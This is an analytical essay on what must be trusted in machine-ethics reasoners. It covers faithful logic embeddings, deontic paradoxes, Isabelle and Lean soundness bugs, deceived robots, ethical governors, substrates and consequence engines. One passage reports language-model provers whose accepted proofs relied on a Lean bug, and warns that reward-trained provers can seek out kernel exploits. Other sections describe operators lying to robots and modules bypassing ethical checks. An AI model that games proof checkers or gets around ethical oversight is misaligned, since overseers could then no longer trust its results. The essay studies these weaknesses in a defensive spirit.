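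Singh's base logic, that of Carmo and Jones, needs a richer definition. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, print one version. Without the part that tracks who is speaking and where, it is

$$O\{\varphi \mid \sigma\} := \lambda w.\ ob\,\sigma\,\varphi,$$

where $ob$ takes a context $\sigma$ and tells which statements are obligatory in it. The definition leaves open what $ob$ returns. Carmo and Jones constrain it with several axioms, and anyone who uses the logic has to trust those as well.

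### Showing that the translation is faithful

Isabelle reasons about the translated formula, but the user wants to know about the original. The translation is faithful if the two always agree:

$$\varphi \text{ is valid in the deontic logic} \iff \forall w\,(\lfloor\varphi\rfloor\,w) \text{ is valid in HOL},$$

where $\lfloor\varphi\rfloor$ is the translation of $\varphi$. Read from right to left, this is soundness, and it keeps the engine from proving obligations that the deontic logic does not contain. The other direction is completeness, which ensures that no valid formula gets lost in translation.

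A single wrong symbol can ruin the definition of $O$. If someone types $\exists v$ instead of $\forall v$, $O\varphi$ means "there is some world $v$ such that, if $v$ is ideal, $\varphi$ is true in $v$". Any world that is not ideal makes this true, because the "if" part is false there. So if any world is not ideal, everything is obligatory, including both giving the drug and withholding it. The kernel would still accept the proofs, because they are valid HOL proofs about a badly defined operator.

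A mathematician can prove faithfulness on paper, but then the paper proof joins the trusted base. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, moves the proof into Isabelle by defining the same logic more than once. In a "deep" embedding, formulas are pieces of data, and a separate definition states when each kind of formula is true, copied clause by clause from the textbook. In a "shallow" embedding, like the one above, a formula simply is a function in HOL. Shallow embeddings differ in how much they carry along. The "maximal" one passes the set of worlds $W$, the relation $R$ and the table $V$ of basic truths to every formula, while the "minimal" one fixes these in advance and passes only the current world. For the operator □ ("necessarily"), which has the same form as $O$, the definitions are:

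| Embedding | Definition of □φ |
|---|---|
| Deep | □φ is true at $w$ in the model $\langle W,R,V\rangle$ iff φ is true at every $v$ with $R\,w\,v$ |
| Maximal shallow | $\lambda W\,R\,V\,w.\ \forall v\,(R\,w\,v \to \varphi\,W\,R\,V\,v)$ |
| Minimal shallow | $\lambda w.\ \forall v\,(R\,w\,v \to \varphi\,v)$ |

All of these definitions are written in one system, so Isabelle can prove that they agree. The natural proof is by induction on the structure of a formula. The versions agree on the basic statements, since each looks them up in $V$. If they agree on φ in every world, they also agree on □φ, because they evaluate φ in the same worlds. The mistyped $\exists v$ would break the proof at that step. Benzmüller reports that Isabelle can find such proofs automatically, which he believes is new.

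A person still has to check that the deep definition matches the textbook, which for this logic means comparing four short clauses. The method has so far covered fairly simple logics. Benzmüller chose propositional modal logic for illustration, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends machine-checked faithfulness to a modal logic with "all" and "some". LogiKEy is one intended application of that work. Neither proof covers the Carmo and Jones logic or Singh's extension of it, which adds persons and maxims.

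### Why the choice of logic is itself trusted

A faithful translation of an unsuitable logic gives unsuitable verdicts. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known demonstration in 1963, and it carries over easily to the hospital robot. Let $a$ be "the robot raises the alarm":

1. The robot ought not to give the drug: $O\neg g$.
2. It ought to be that if the robot does not give the drug, it does not raise the alarm: $O(\neg g \to \neg a)$.
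3. If the robot does give the drug, it ought to raise the alarm: $g \to Oa$.
4. The robot gives the drug: $g$.

The story is consistent, and hospitals often write rules like these, but formalizing it in standard deontic logic leads to a contradiction. Lines 1 and 2 imply that the robot stays silent in every ideal world, while lines 3 and 4 imply that it raises the alarm in every ideal world. The logic assumes that at least one ideal world exists, so in that world the alarm both sounds and does not sound.

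Rewording a line does not help much. If line 3 becomes $O(g \to a)$, to match line 2, the contradiction goes away, but line 3 now follows from line 1, because the robot does not give the drug in any ideal world. $O(g \to \neg a)$ follows for the same reason, so it is equally obligatory that if the robot gives the drug, it keeps quiet. If line 2 instead becomes $\neg g \to O\neg a$, it follows from line 4 and adds nothing.

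Carmo and Jones designed their logic for cases like this, in which a second duty takes over when someone breaks the first. It keeps the duties in separate contexts, $O\{\neg a \mid \neg g\}$ and $O\{a \mid g\}$. It also defines what is obligatory now in terms of $av\,w$, the worlds still open at $w$:

$$O_a\varphi := \lambda w.\ ob\,(av\,w)\,\varphi \,\wedge\, \exists x\,(av\,w\,x \wedge \neg(\varphi\,x)).$$

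Once the robot has given the drug, it has done so in every open world, and the duty to raise the alarm takes effect. The second half of the formula requires that the robot could still fail to raise it, since nobody has a duty to do what will happen anyway. Another operator covers the worlds that were possible before, so the system can still report that the robot should not have given the drug.

With the same rules and facts, the robot must call for help under one logic, while the other yields a contradiction from which every verdict follows. The logic is therefore as much a part of the trusted base as the rule about allergies. LogiKEy lets designers experiment with the logic, and Benzmüller and colleagues allow them to go back and change it when an application runs into trouble. This flexibility is useful, but a designer who adjusts the logic until a few examples come out right may also change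 verdicts that nobody checked. Automatic tests can catch some of these problems. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to check whether their logic makes everything that happens obligatory, and it found a counterexample showing that the logic doesn't, but a logic can pass that test and still be wrong for hospital rules.

### A contradiction in Isabelle/HOL

Mathematicians have proved HOL itself consistent relative to set theory. Isabelle/HOL adds features for convenience, and one of them, overloading, caused the failure that Kunčar and Popescu (2019) analysed in *A consistent foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, the journal version of a 2015 conference paper. Overloading lets one name have different definitions for different types, as "+" does for numbers and vectors. Isabelle let users declare a name first and define it later, with other definitions in between.

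*A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* gives an example that exploits the gap. It declares a constant $c$ without defining it, defines a new type whose members are "true" and the truth value of $c$, and then defines $c$ as the statement that this type has at least two different members. If $c$ is true, the type has only one member, so $c$ is false. If $c$ is false, the type has two members, so $c$ is true. Isabelle used to accept these definitions, and a user could prove "False" from them by ordinary steps through the kernel.

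In the 2015 debate, Wenzel denied that this was a bug. The manual described type definitions as axiomatic, so in his view users were responsible for avoiding nonsense. Nipkow answered that nobody wanted this behaviour, that a cycle check would prevent it, and that certification agencies were getting worried. They disagreed over whether the software or everyone who writes definitions in it has to be trusted. Nipkow also cited experiments that found no circular definitions of this kind in Isabelle's own library or the public archive of Isabelle proofs, so no known result depended on the flaw.

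The repair tracks dependencies between constants and types together and rejects circular ones. Isabelle2014 no longer accepts the example with the correction patch for *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* installed. Popescu later explained on the mailing list that the accompanying proof shows that overloaded constants and type definitions are jointly consistent under these checks.

### Bugs around verified software

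In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied where verified systems fail in practice. They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate data across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or make them return wrong results.

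The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none there. In a mailing-list post that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they say the bugs they found were in the specification, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. According to the lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a specification can also guarantee too little or too much.

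Three systems are a small sample, and none of them made moral decisions. But the pattern fits Singh's case, where the printed proofs are valid and the problem came from a definition. An ethical reasoner also has a shim layer, the code that translates a chart into formulas and locks a drawer based on the verdict.

### AI provers and the summer of 2026

Most proof assistants were developed among people who wanted their proofs to be correct. In 2015 Tjark Weber warned his colleagues that Isabelle relies on its users' good faith. An Isabelle file can contain program code, so the system's output can't be trusted when it processes a hostile file. AI provers have since made it less safe to assume good faith, because developers train them by rewarding proofs that the software accepts.

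Lean's "apply?" command searches the library for a fact that would complete the current step. In versions before 4.20.0, the command could report success even though no theorem had gone through the normal kernel check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three supposed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for theorem proving, to this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints another attempt by the same model, on a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition. It looks like a normal proof by induction, but the inductive step tries two automatic methods and then falls back on "apply?". When the auditors deleted the fallback, the proof no longer compiled.

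That was a front-end bug, and the kernel never saw the missing step. Bugs in the kernel are more serious. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) uses the usual name, a soundness bug, for a kernel error that allows a proof of "False", and *The Equational Theories Project* distinguishes this from deriving "False" out of contradictory assumptions. People found several soundness bugs in Lean within two months of 2026, often with AI help:

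- On 22 July Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" three days later, and a fix followed within an hour.
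- On 14 September Lean (2026) closed three more routes to "False", which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker meant to catch errors in Lean's kernel. The two programs did not share a bug, but a single proof can exploit a different bug in each (Lean, 2026). A test for single failures misses this case, and a search aimed at getting a proof accepted can target it.

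One of the September bugs came from a shortcut in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal. The kernel stored its positive results, and if it had found $A$ equal to $B$ and $B$ equal to $C$, it also treated $A$ as equal to $C$. But its equality test misses some true cases, so the kernel could treat two expressions as equal when the test alone would not, depending on the order of earlier checks. An attacker could use this to derive "False". Another way to derive "False" used a bug in the code that manages memory, outside the kernel's logic, and needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free.

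All three September exploits require a specially constructed input, so a team that checks only its own honest work faces little risk from them. The risk is greater if a language model writes the formal proofs and its training rewards it for getting them accepted. These bugs are in Lean, but Isabelle's developers don't claim that Isabelle is immune. The July 2026 Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and Kubota quotes Wenzel's warning that no LCF-style prover has ever been entirely correct.

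### Checkers with proofs of their own

Some researchers have responded to such failures by proving the checker correct. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach addressed Isabelle's overloading problem by turning Kunčar and Popescu's pen-and-paper argument into the first machine-checked consistency proof for HOL with overloading. *A Verified Cyclicity Checker* (2022) verifies the program that detects circular definitions. The checker's code is part of the project behind Candle, a version of the prover HOL Light whose developers proved it sound down to the machine code. In 2021 Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf also verified a checker for the logic underlying Isabelle/HOL. It rechecks completed proofs, though slowly.

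These projects shrink the trusted base without eliminating it. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach worked in HOL4, another descendant of LCF, so their theorem depends on HOL4's kernel and on their definition of consistency. However, a false result would now require an error in HOL4 as well as one in Isabelle, and the definition is far shorter than the code it describes. A moral verdict gains this protection only if users run the verified checker on its proof, rather than relying on Isabelle's ordinary kernel alone.

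## Robots with simple rules: what comes in and what goes around the reasoner

Even a reasoner that never draws a wrong conclusion can judge only the case it receives. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, isolated this problem with a thought experiment. A robot stands in a room with towers of soda cans in different colours. It has a record of who owns the cans of each colour, and its only rule is never to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. This rule is trivial to apply, so the reasoner makes no mistakes, and any wrong the robot does must come from the reasoner's inputs. The operator wants the red tower knocked down but owns only the other towers, and the red tower's owner is away.

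### From a command to its effects

The first version of the robot, M1, refuses the order to knock down the red tower but obeys simple movement commands, such as "turn left" and "go straight". The operator steers M1 until it faces the tower and then orders it to go straight, and M1 drives into the cans. The rule about towers does not stop M1, because nothing in M1's knowledge connects "go straight" with a falling tower. The trusted base therefore includes the rules that predict the effects of each act.

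The missing rule is easy to write but isn't enough, because the red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may topple onto it. Briggs expects the list of rules to grow quickly if the robot can also move towers, throw things and repaint cans. Repainting seems especially awkward because the robot identifies owners by colour. Once painted green, the red tower would count as the operator's, and the robot could knock it down without apparently breaking its rule.

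Even if a programmer supplied every rule that could matter, the robot would still have to work out what follows from them, and four movement commands alone make $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, different sequences of ten steps. The frame problem here is to determine which effects of an act are worth inferring at all. Briggs illustrates it with a series of robots imagined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The first fails because it misses a basic effect of its own action. The second is too busy inferring irrelevant effects to do its job, and the last is too busy listing the effects it has chosen to ignore. The ethical rule offers little help, because an effect that looks irrelevant, such as a wobble in the next tower, may lead to the forbidden result.

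The robot's search for possible harm, like a search for a proof, has to stop at some point, and whatever decides when to stop becomes part of the trusted base. If the robot acts whenever it has found no harm in the time allowed, an operator can get it to cause harm by using a plan too long for it to trace in that time. A robot that waits until it has finished searching may never act. Briggs gives the example of a weapons robot that computes millions of ways its operators might misuse it while an enemy attacks, and worries that such paralysis would persuade decision-makers to leave ethics out of robots altogether.

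### When the operator lies

The next version, GI-1 (short for "gullible idiot"), can predict that going straight will destroy the tower, and it can also take in statements in ordinary language. Its designers assume, as the designers of a flight-booking program might, that users cooperate and say what they believe to be true, so GI-1 accepts everything the operator tells it as true. When the operator says that its sensor is broken and that the tower is really green, GI-1 knocks the tower down. The failure lies in its policy for choosing between what people say and what the sensors report.

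GI-2 can test its own sensors and gives their readings priority over the operator's statements, so the lie about the colour fails. The operator then says that the tower's former owner has given it away, and GI-2 knocks it down. A better camera would not have helped, because a change of ownership does not alter how the cans look. The trusted base now includes the sensor test, the ownership records and the policy on who may change them. A hospital robot has the same weakness if it accepts a visitor's claim that the doctor has cancelled an allergy warning.

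GI/PS-1 overcorrects by adding a "paranoid skeptic". Once an operator gives an order that breaks the rule, the robot stops believing anything that operator says. This defeats the liar, but it prevents honest users who forgot which tower was which from explaining their mistake. The robot would also wrongly refuse someone who really had just bought the red tower. A more careful liar can still succeed by claiming to have received the tower as a gift before ordering its destruction, because the robot still believes the operator at that point and accepts the order.

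Briggs concludes that the robot must distinguish a malicious order from a mistaken one. To do so, it could find out whether the operator knows the rule, realizes that the command will destroy the tower, and wants it carried out anyway. An honest operator, told that going straight would knock over the red tower, will probably apologize. This check adds a model of the operator's beliefs and intentions to the trusted base. Much of the evidence for that model comes from the person whose honesty is in question, and Briggs does not claim to have a full solution. Because the robots are imaginary, the story is not evidence of how often such tricks would work in practice, but it shows that improving the reasoner would not stop any of them.

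### Estimates inside a prohibition

The rule about the cans is simple to state in terms of facts, namely whether a tower falls and who owns it, but many serious rules refer to quantities that someone has to estimate. The standard example in machine ethics is the ethical governor for autonomous weapons that Ronald Arkin and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

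The governor intercepts any lethal action that the weapon's controller proposes. It first turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack violates any prohibition, the governor blocks it. Otherwise, it checks for an obligation to attack and blocks the attack if there is none. If there is one, it searches for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to destroy the target with as little collateral damage as possible.

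In one simulated scenario, a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The prototype assigns its 500-pound bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, and assumes that the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet and harms non-combatants within 2,000 feet. These figures are hypothetical, but the governor needs figures like them to apply its rules. Suppose a proposed impact point is 600 feet from the hospital, and the bomb really damages buildings within 700 feet. Because its damage radius is too small, the governor would find that the attack does not violate the ban on damaging hospitals. The attack would then damage the hospital, even though the ban is stated correctly and the governor's logic is sound.

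The limit on civilian harm depends even more directly on an estimate. For a target of low priority, the second of five levels, the prototype permits "low" collateral damage and forbids "medium". Someone has to make a moral judgement about where that line falls, and the software has to predict which side of it an attack will land on. In the convoy scenario, the governor chooses a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. A rule-based design can therefore contain a small consequence-based one, along with the world model it requires.

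Arkin's group assumed that a system could eventually identify targets accurately and report how certain it was, despite the confusion of battle. Dennis and Fisher point out that their case studies rest on this assumption and supply this information as part of the scenario. The tests therefore examined how the governor uses evidence but did not examine whether a real drone could get it.

Arkin proposed two safeguards against mistakes by the governor. One raises a "guilt" counter when the robot learns that it has acted unethically, and the robot then behaves more cautiously. The other lets a human operator override the governor after entering credentials, which the system stores for later review. Briggs thinks the override would also help with the overload from the frame problem. But the override offers little protection against a dishonest operator, because it gives the final decision to the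 person whose orders the robot was supposed to check. The stored credentials may deter that person, but they help investigators only after the harm has occurred.

### A check beneath every module

An operator who can remove the governor doesn't need to feed it false information. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and delete its ethical software, which runs as one program among many. The paper compares such software to a car's speed limiter, which owners can often disable without making the car harder to drive.

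Their other story is about a hospital robot and COLT, a module that a start-up sells to give robots empathy. The robot is caring for a man with terminal leukaemia whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets when he dies. Among his belongings, the robot finds a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT decides that this is right and instructs the robot to do the same.

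Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose that every robot's operating system include an "ethical substrate", a layer between the sensors and motors and all the higher-level software. Every plan must pass through this layer, and ideally so must every software change, such as installing COLT. Researchers' success in verifying operating-system kernels partly inspired the design. It resembles the Orange Book's requirement that every request for a file pass through the checked part of the computer.

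The substrate can check a module only if the module has a description in logic. The description lists the states the module declares obligatory, optional and forbidden, and includes a knowledge base of the module's information and abilities. The module itself may work in any way, "even by throwing darts at a wall", as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put it.

### Two harmless modules and a forbidden act

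A worked example shows why checking modules one at a time is not enough. It uses standard deontic logic, despite its known paradoxes. The letters stand for the following: the robot takes care of the patient's needs ($T$), the patient needs money ($N$), the robot gives money ($G$), the robot has money ($H$), the robot sells drugs ($D$), the robot has another, legal way to earn money ($L$), and the robot does something illegal ($I$).

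| Source | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| COLT | $T$ is obligatory |
| GEN, a module that gathers information | $N$ and $\neg L$ |
| The robot's own knowledge | $T$; $(T \wedge N) \to G$; $G \to H$; $H \to (D \vee L)$; $D \to I$ |
| The robot's designers | $I$ is forbidden |

A separate check takes one module's description, adds the robot's own knowledge and looks for a contradiction. COLT passes because its check doesn't include the fact that the patient is poor. GEN's check derives $I$, since the printed list of the robot's knowledge includes $T$. But the list omits the designers' ban on illegal acts, so $I$ contradicts nothing and GEN passes too.

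The substrate puts everything together:

1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs and the patient needs money, so the robot gives money: $G$.
2. To give money it must have money: $H$.
3. To have money it must sell drugs or earn it legally: $D \vee L$.
4. It has no legal way to earn money, so it sells drugs: $D$.
5. Selling drugs is illegal: $I$.
6. Illegal acts are forbidden, so the robot does not do them: $\neg I$. This contradicts step 5.

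Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that SNARK, an automatic theorem prover, finds the inconsistency.

The last step produces a contradiction only if the check assumes that the robot obeys the ban. In standard deontic logic, a ban on $I$ means that $\neg I$ is obligatory, which is consistent with $I$ because agents sometimes do what they ought not to do. With the added assumption, the check tests whether the robot can fulfil all its duties at once, which is a sensible test but a different one. Another route would be to infer a duty to break the law from the duty to take care of the patient, but the logic allows that only if $T \to I$ is a theorem, and here $T \to I$ depends on facts about one patient's finances. Someone has to choose how the substrate turns duties into premises, and a poor choice could make it miss conflicts or report false ones.

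A contradiction also doesn't show which premise is at fault. If it appears when someone installs a new module, the substrate can reject that module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest an automatic repair that makes the fewest changes needed to restore consistency. But a single change could delete the ban on illegal acts, which would let the robot sell drugs, or the statement that the patient needs money, which would make the robot ignore his poverty. Counting changes cannot distinguish a good repair from a terrible one, so the repair procedure needs another way to choose, which also has to be right.

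### What the substrate leaves to trust

If the substrate works, a module's inner workings are no longer part of the trusted base, at least for what the substrate checks. COLT's makers, who have no expertise in ethics and no commercial reason to acquire it, therefore don't have to build a module with good judgement.

They do have to supply an accurate description of it. If COLT's description omits its duty to take care of the patient's needs, and $T$ is not already among the robot's facts, the contradiction disappears even though COLT itself is unchanged. The descriptions may come with the modules or from an automatic process, so either the vendor or that process joins the trusted base. After a repair, someone also has to apply the description's changes to the module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe this as the reverse of producing the description but give no method for it. It would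 be difficult with a neural network, which has no line of code that states the duty.

The substrate approves a plan when it finds no contradiction, so it needs a complete check, as does the robot that treats "no prohibition found" as "permissible". The check also depends on the facts in the descriptions. If GEN omits the fact that the robot has no legal way to earn money, step 4 fails and the plan passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention in a footnote that COLT might invent an equally addictive drug that no law yet covers. Step 5 would then fail, and a ban on illegal acts would not stop the robot from selling the drug.

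The system must also guarantee that nothing bypasses the substrate. Placing the substrate close to the motors makes it harder to bypass, but the commands at that level may be no more informative than M1's "go straight". A substrate that receives only instructions to move an arm must infer that the movement hands a customer a bag of drugs. One that receives higher-level plans has more meaningful descriptions, but it relies on the motors to do what the plans describe. The frame problem therefore recurs inside the component that was meant to make the other modules safe.

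In 2015 the proposal was still mainly a design. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had no access to hospital or military robots at the operating-system level, and they wrote that the substrate would need formal verification, which few people are trained to do. The system they were building with other laboratories did not meet their own requirement. Its ethical layers ran only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, starting with a fast, shallow check that determined whether slower reasoning was necessary. Anything that first check missed never reached the more careful layers.

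*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, which enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules while a robot runs. In a demonstration, the humanoid robot ARI guided a user through an exercise and, when the rule required it, asked whether to rest, stop or continue. The enforcer triggers these behaviours by sending messages over channels in ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. ARI carried out the right behaviour for the context, but the demonstration covered only one representative rule and did not test whether other software could bypass the enforcer.

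### Separating evidence from judgement

The can robot and the weapons governor both go wrong mainly because of what reaches the reasoner, which is a reason to separate gathering evidence from judging it. Dennis and Fisher propose an "ethical arbiter" that receives reports from several "evidential reasoners", each responsible for one concern, such as safety or privacy. The evidential reasoners need different methods because a simulation can predict whether a robot will hit someone but is little help in judging whether it threatens that person's free choice. The arbiter combines the reports, weighs competing concerns and passes its verdict to the rest of the robot. Because it works on logical statements and explicit rules, people can verify it without first verifying the sensors.

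Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out a way to do this. Instead of trying to prove that nothing bad ever happens, they prove something about the program's beliefs, meaning the statements it has stored as true:

$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\,B\,\neg\text{bad}.$$

Here $\Box$ means "at all future moments" and $B$ means "the program believes that". A model checker goes through all possible runs of the program, feeding it every combination of inputs it might receive, so nobody has to model the outside world. The guarantee covers the program's decisions whatever information comes in but, as Dennis and colleagues make clear, it does not cover the effects of those decisions.

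GI-1 satisfies the formula while doing what its rule forbids, because when it drives into the red tower, it believes that the tower is green and belongs to the operator. M1 is a less clear case. Dennis and colleagues express the property in English as the agent never believing that something bad happens, and M1 meets that condition because it has no belief about what happens to the tower. But the formula requires a belief that nothing bad happens, and M1 would satisfy it only if the program counted a missing belief in harm as a belief in safety.

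Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a check of this kind on an arbiter that ranks a robot's possible tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Each report rates one task in a pair as better under a law, or rates the two as equal, and the model checker tried every combination of reports. Three tasks make three pairs, so there are 27 combinations for a single law. They verified that whenever the arbiter chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second. They did not establish that these priorities were right, and because the reports came from the test environment, the check could not show whether a real robot's reports would be true.

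An arbiter can also apply its principle faithfully and still reach a disastrous verdict. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home where a fire breaks out at night. People need light to find their way out, so the home should turn on the lights and start an evacuation. The designers had scored the lights at −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety at +10. But the home followed a principle that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The lights were a bad effect and a necessary means of escape, so the home did not evacuate anyone. Dennis and Fisher argue that stakeholders could easily have approved this description without noticing the problem. Testing whether the home always evacuates during a fire would catch it, but someone has to think of the test and already know the right answer.

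Verifying the evidence is harder, partly because it is difficult to state what correct evidence would be. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of specialists in verification and robotics. They call for new specification languages because existing ones do not capture what it means for a computer-vision system to be correct. For many such systems, one can at most hope to establish that they work with some probability on data similar to their training data. The problem is becoming more pressing as machine learning moves into ethical governors. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), for example, presents a design for robot manipulation that combines learning-based perception and a continuous estimate of ethical risk with symbolic checks of the rules.

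Farrell and colleagues suggest connecting the parts through assumptions and guarantees. The arbiter's proof might assume that every report of a person in the robot's path is correct, and the detector would have to guarantee this. If tests show only that the detector is right 99% of the time and the robot uses it 1,000 times a day, the arbiter will receive about ten false reports a day, and its proof won't cover those cases.

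The two parts must also use the same definitions. Farrell and colleagues list as an open question whether different verification techniques, applied to different parts of a system, are verifying the same property. For example, an arbiter might be proven to always obey a rule against attacks "near" a hospital, while the detector's engineers tested it with "near" set at 100 metres. Both parts could pass every check even if the person who wrote the rule meant 500 metres.

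## A robot that simulates consequences

The governors and arbiters described so far get their predictions of harm from elsewhere, such as a table of blast radii or a test environment. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small robot that makes its own predictions. Before it acts, it simulates what would happen to itself and to anyone nearby for each action it could take. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call this mechanism a "consequence engine". Because the design is consequence-based, most of its trusted computing base is the simulation and the scores.

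### Thirty short futures, twice a second

The engine works in a loop:

1. A tracking system reports the positions of the robot and the people, and which way the people are heading.
2. For one candidate act, a simulator plays the scene forward by 10 seconds.
3. An evaluator scores the danger to the robot and to each person in that simulated future.
4. The engine repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other candidate act.
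5. The "safety/ethical logic", a short set of rules, compares the scores and tells the robot's ordinary controller which acts to prefer.

The loop restarts every half second. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds, or 30 acts for 10 seconds each. With the same computer and simulator, looking 20 seconds ahead would cut the number of acts to 15.

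Winfield and colleagues illustrate the choice with a robot and a person both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
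| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

The rule has two clauses. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an act that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the act least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the second clause applies, and the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still.

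This is a narrow ethics, as Winfield concedes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him that most moral theories give some weight to consequences, so one could claim that the robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". Winfield adds that consequences are a practical place to start because a simulation can estimate them, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows an ethics of duty or virtue.

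### Rescues at a virtual hole

The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One of them, A, had the consequence engine. Others stood in for people and drove straight ahead, avoiding obstacles but unable to detect the hole. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The experimenters gave A the hole's location, and an overhead tracking system supplied each robot's position. The experiments therefore tested A's choices but not its ability to recognize a hazard.

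A's candidate acts were 30 destinations on a grid around the hole and the goal. Because there were so many, Winfield and colleagues replaced the two-clause rule with a numerical score. The score rewarded destinations close to A's goal and penalized those that led into the hole. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, a stronger term favoured moving toward that robot.

Robot A first drove alone. Its direct route to the goal led through the hole, and it went around every time. With one endangered robot in the arena, A left its route in every run and drove close enough to trigger the other robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned that robot away from the hole.

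The third experiment had two endangered robots, both heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gives the counts for the 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A had enough time to save one robot even in the runs where it saved neither. The videos showed that it sometimes "dithers", as Winfield puts it. It started toward one robot, changed course almost immediately when it detected the danger to the other, and lost too much time to reach either. Its successes depended largely on noise. Small differences in starting times and positions sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other, so A was already on its way to that robot.

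The engine starts afresh every half second, which seems to be part of the cause. This made the single rescues reliable, because the engine assumed that the other robot would travel in a perfectly straight line, and each new run corrected the resulting error. But it also means that the engine has no record of which rescue it has begun. Each turn toward a robot in danger was a reasonable verdict on its own, so checking verdicts one at a time would not reveal why no robot was saved.

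Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should decide it. That is a good reason not to let an engineer rank people, but it doesn't rule out choosing at random. If A had picked one robot at random and remembered the choice, it would probably have saved one of them in most of the 14 failed runs without favouring either.

### An error in each part

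The trusted base of this robot has at least six parts. In the example of the person and the hole, an error in any one of them can reverse the verdict even if the others work perfectly.

| Part | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The tracker places the person a metre to one side, clear of the hole and the robot | Every act looks harmless to her, so the robot turns left or stands still and she falls |
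| Model of how others move | The engine assumes she will keep walking, but she has seen the hole and is about to stop | The robot runs into someone who was in no danger |
| Set of acts | The list leaves out "ahead right" | She falls whatever the robot does, so it protects only itself |
| Horizon | She is 12 seconds from the hole and the engine looks 10 seconds ahead | The engine finds no danger, and the robot may start too late |
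| Scores | Someone types 14 instead of 4 for a collision | A fall now counts as better for her than a collision, so the robot lets her fall |
| Selection rule | A programmer puts the robot's safety before the person's | The robot turns left or stands still and she falls |

Once "ahead right" is removed, the person's scores are 10, 10 and 10. The rule's wording treats these as "equally safe", although none of the remaining acts would save her, and the rule has no way to signal that the list of acts may be too short. Leaving out an act can also make the robot intervene more than necessary. A could only choose where to drive, so it could not call out a warning. If a shout would have stopped the person, the collision was unnecessary, even though it was the best act on the list.

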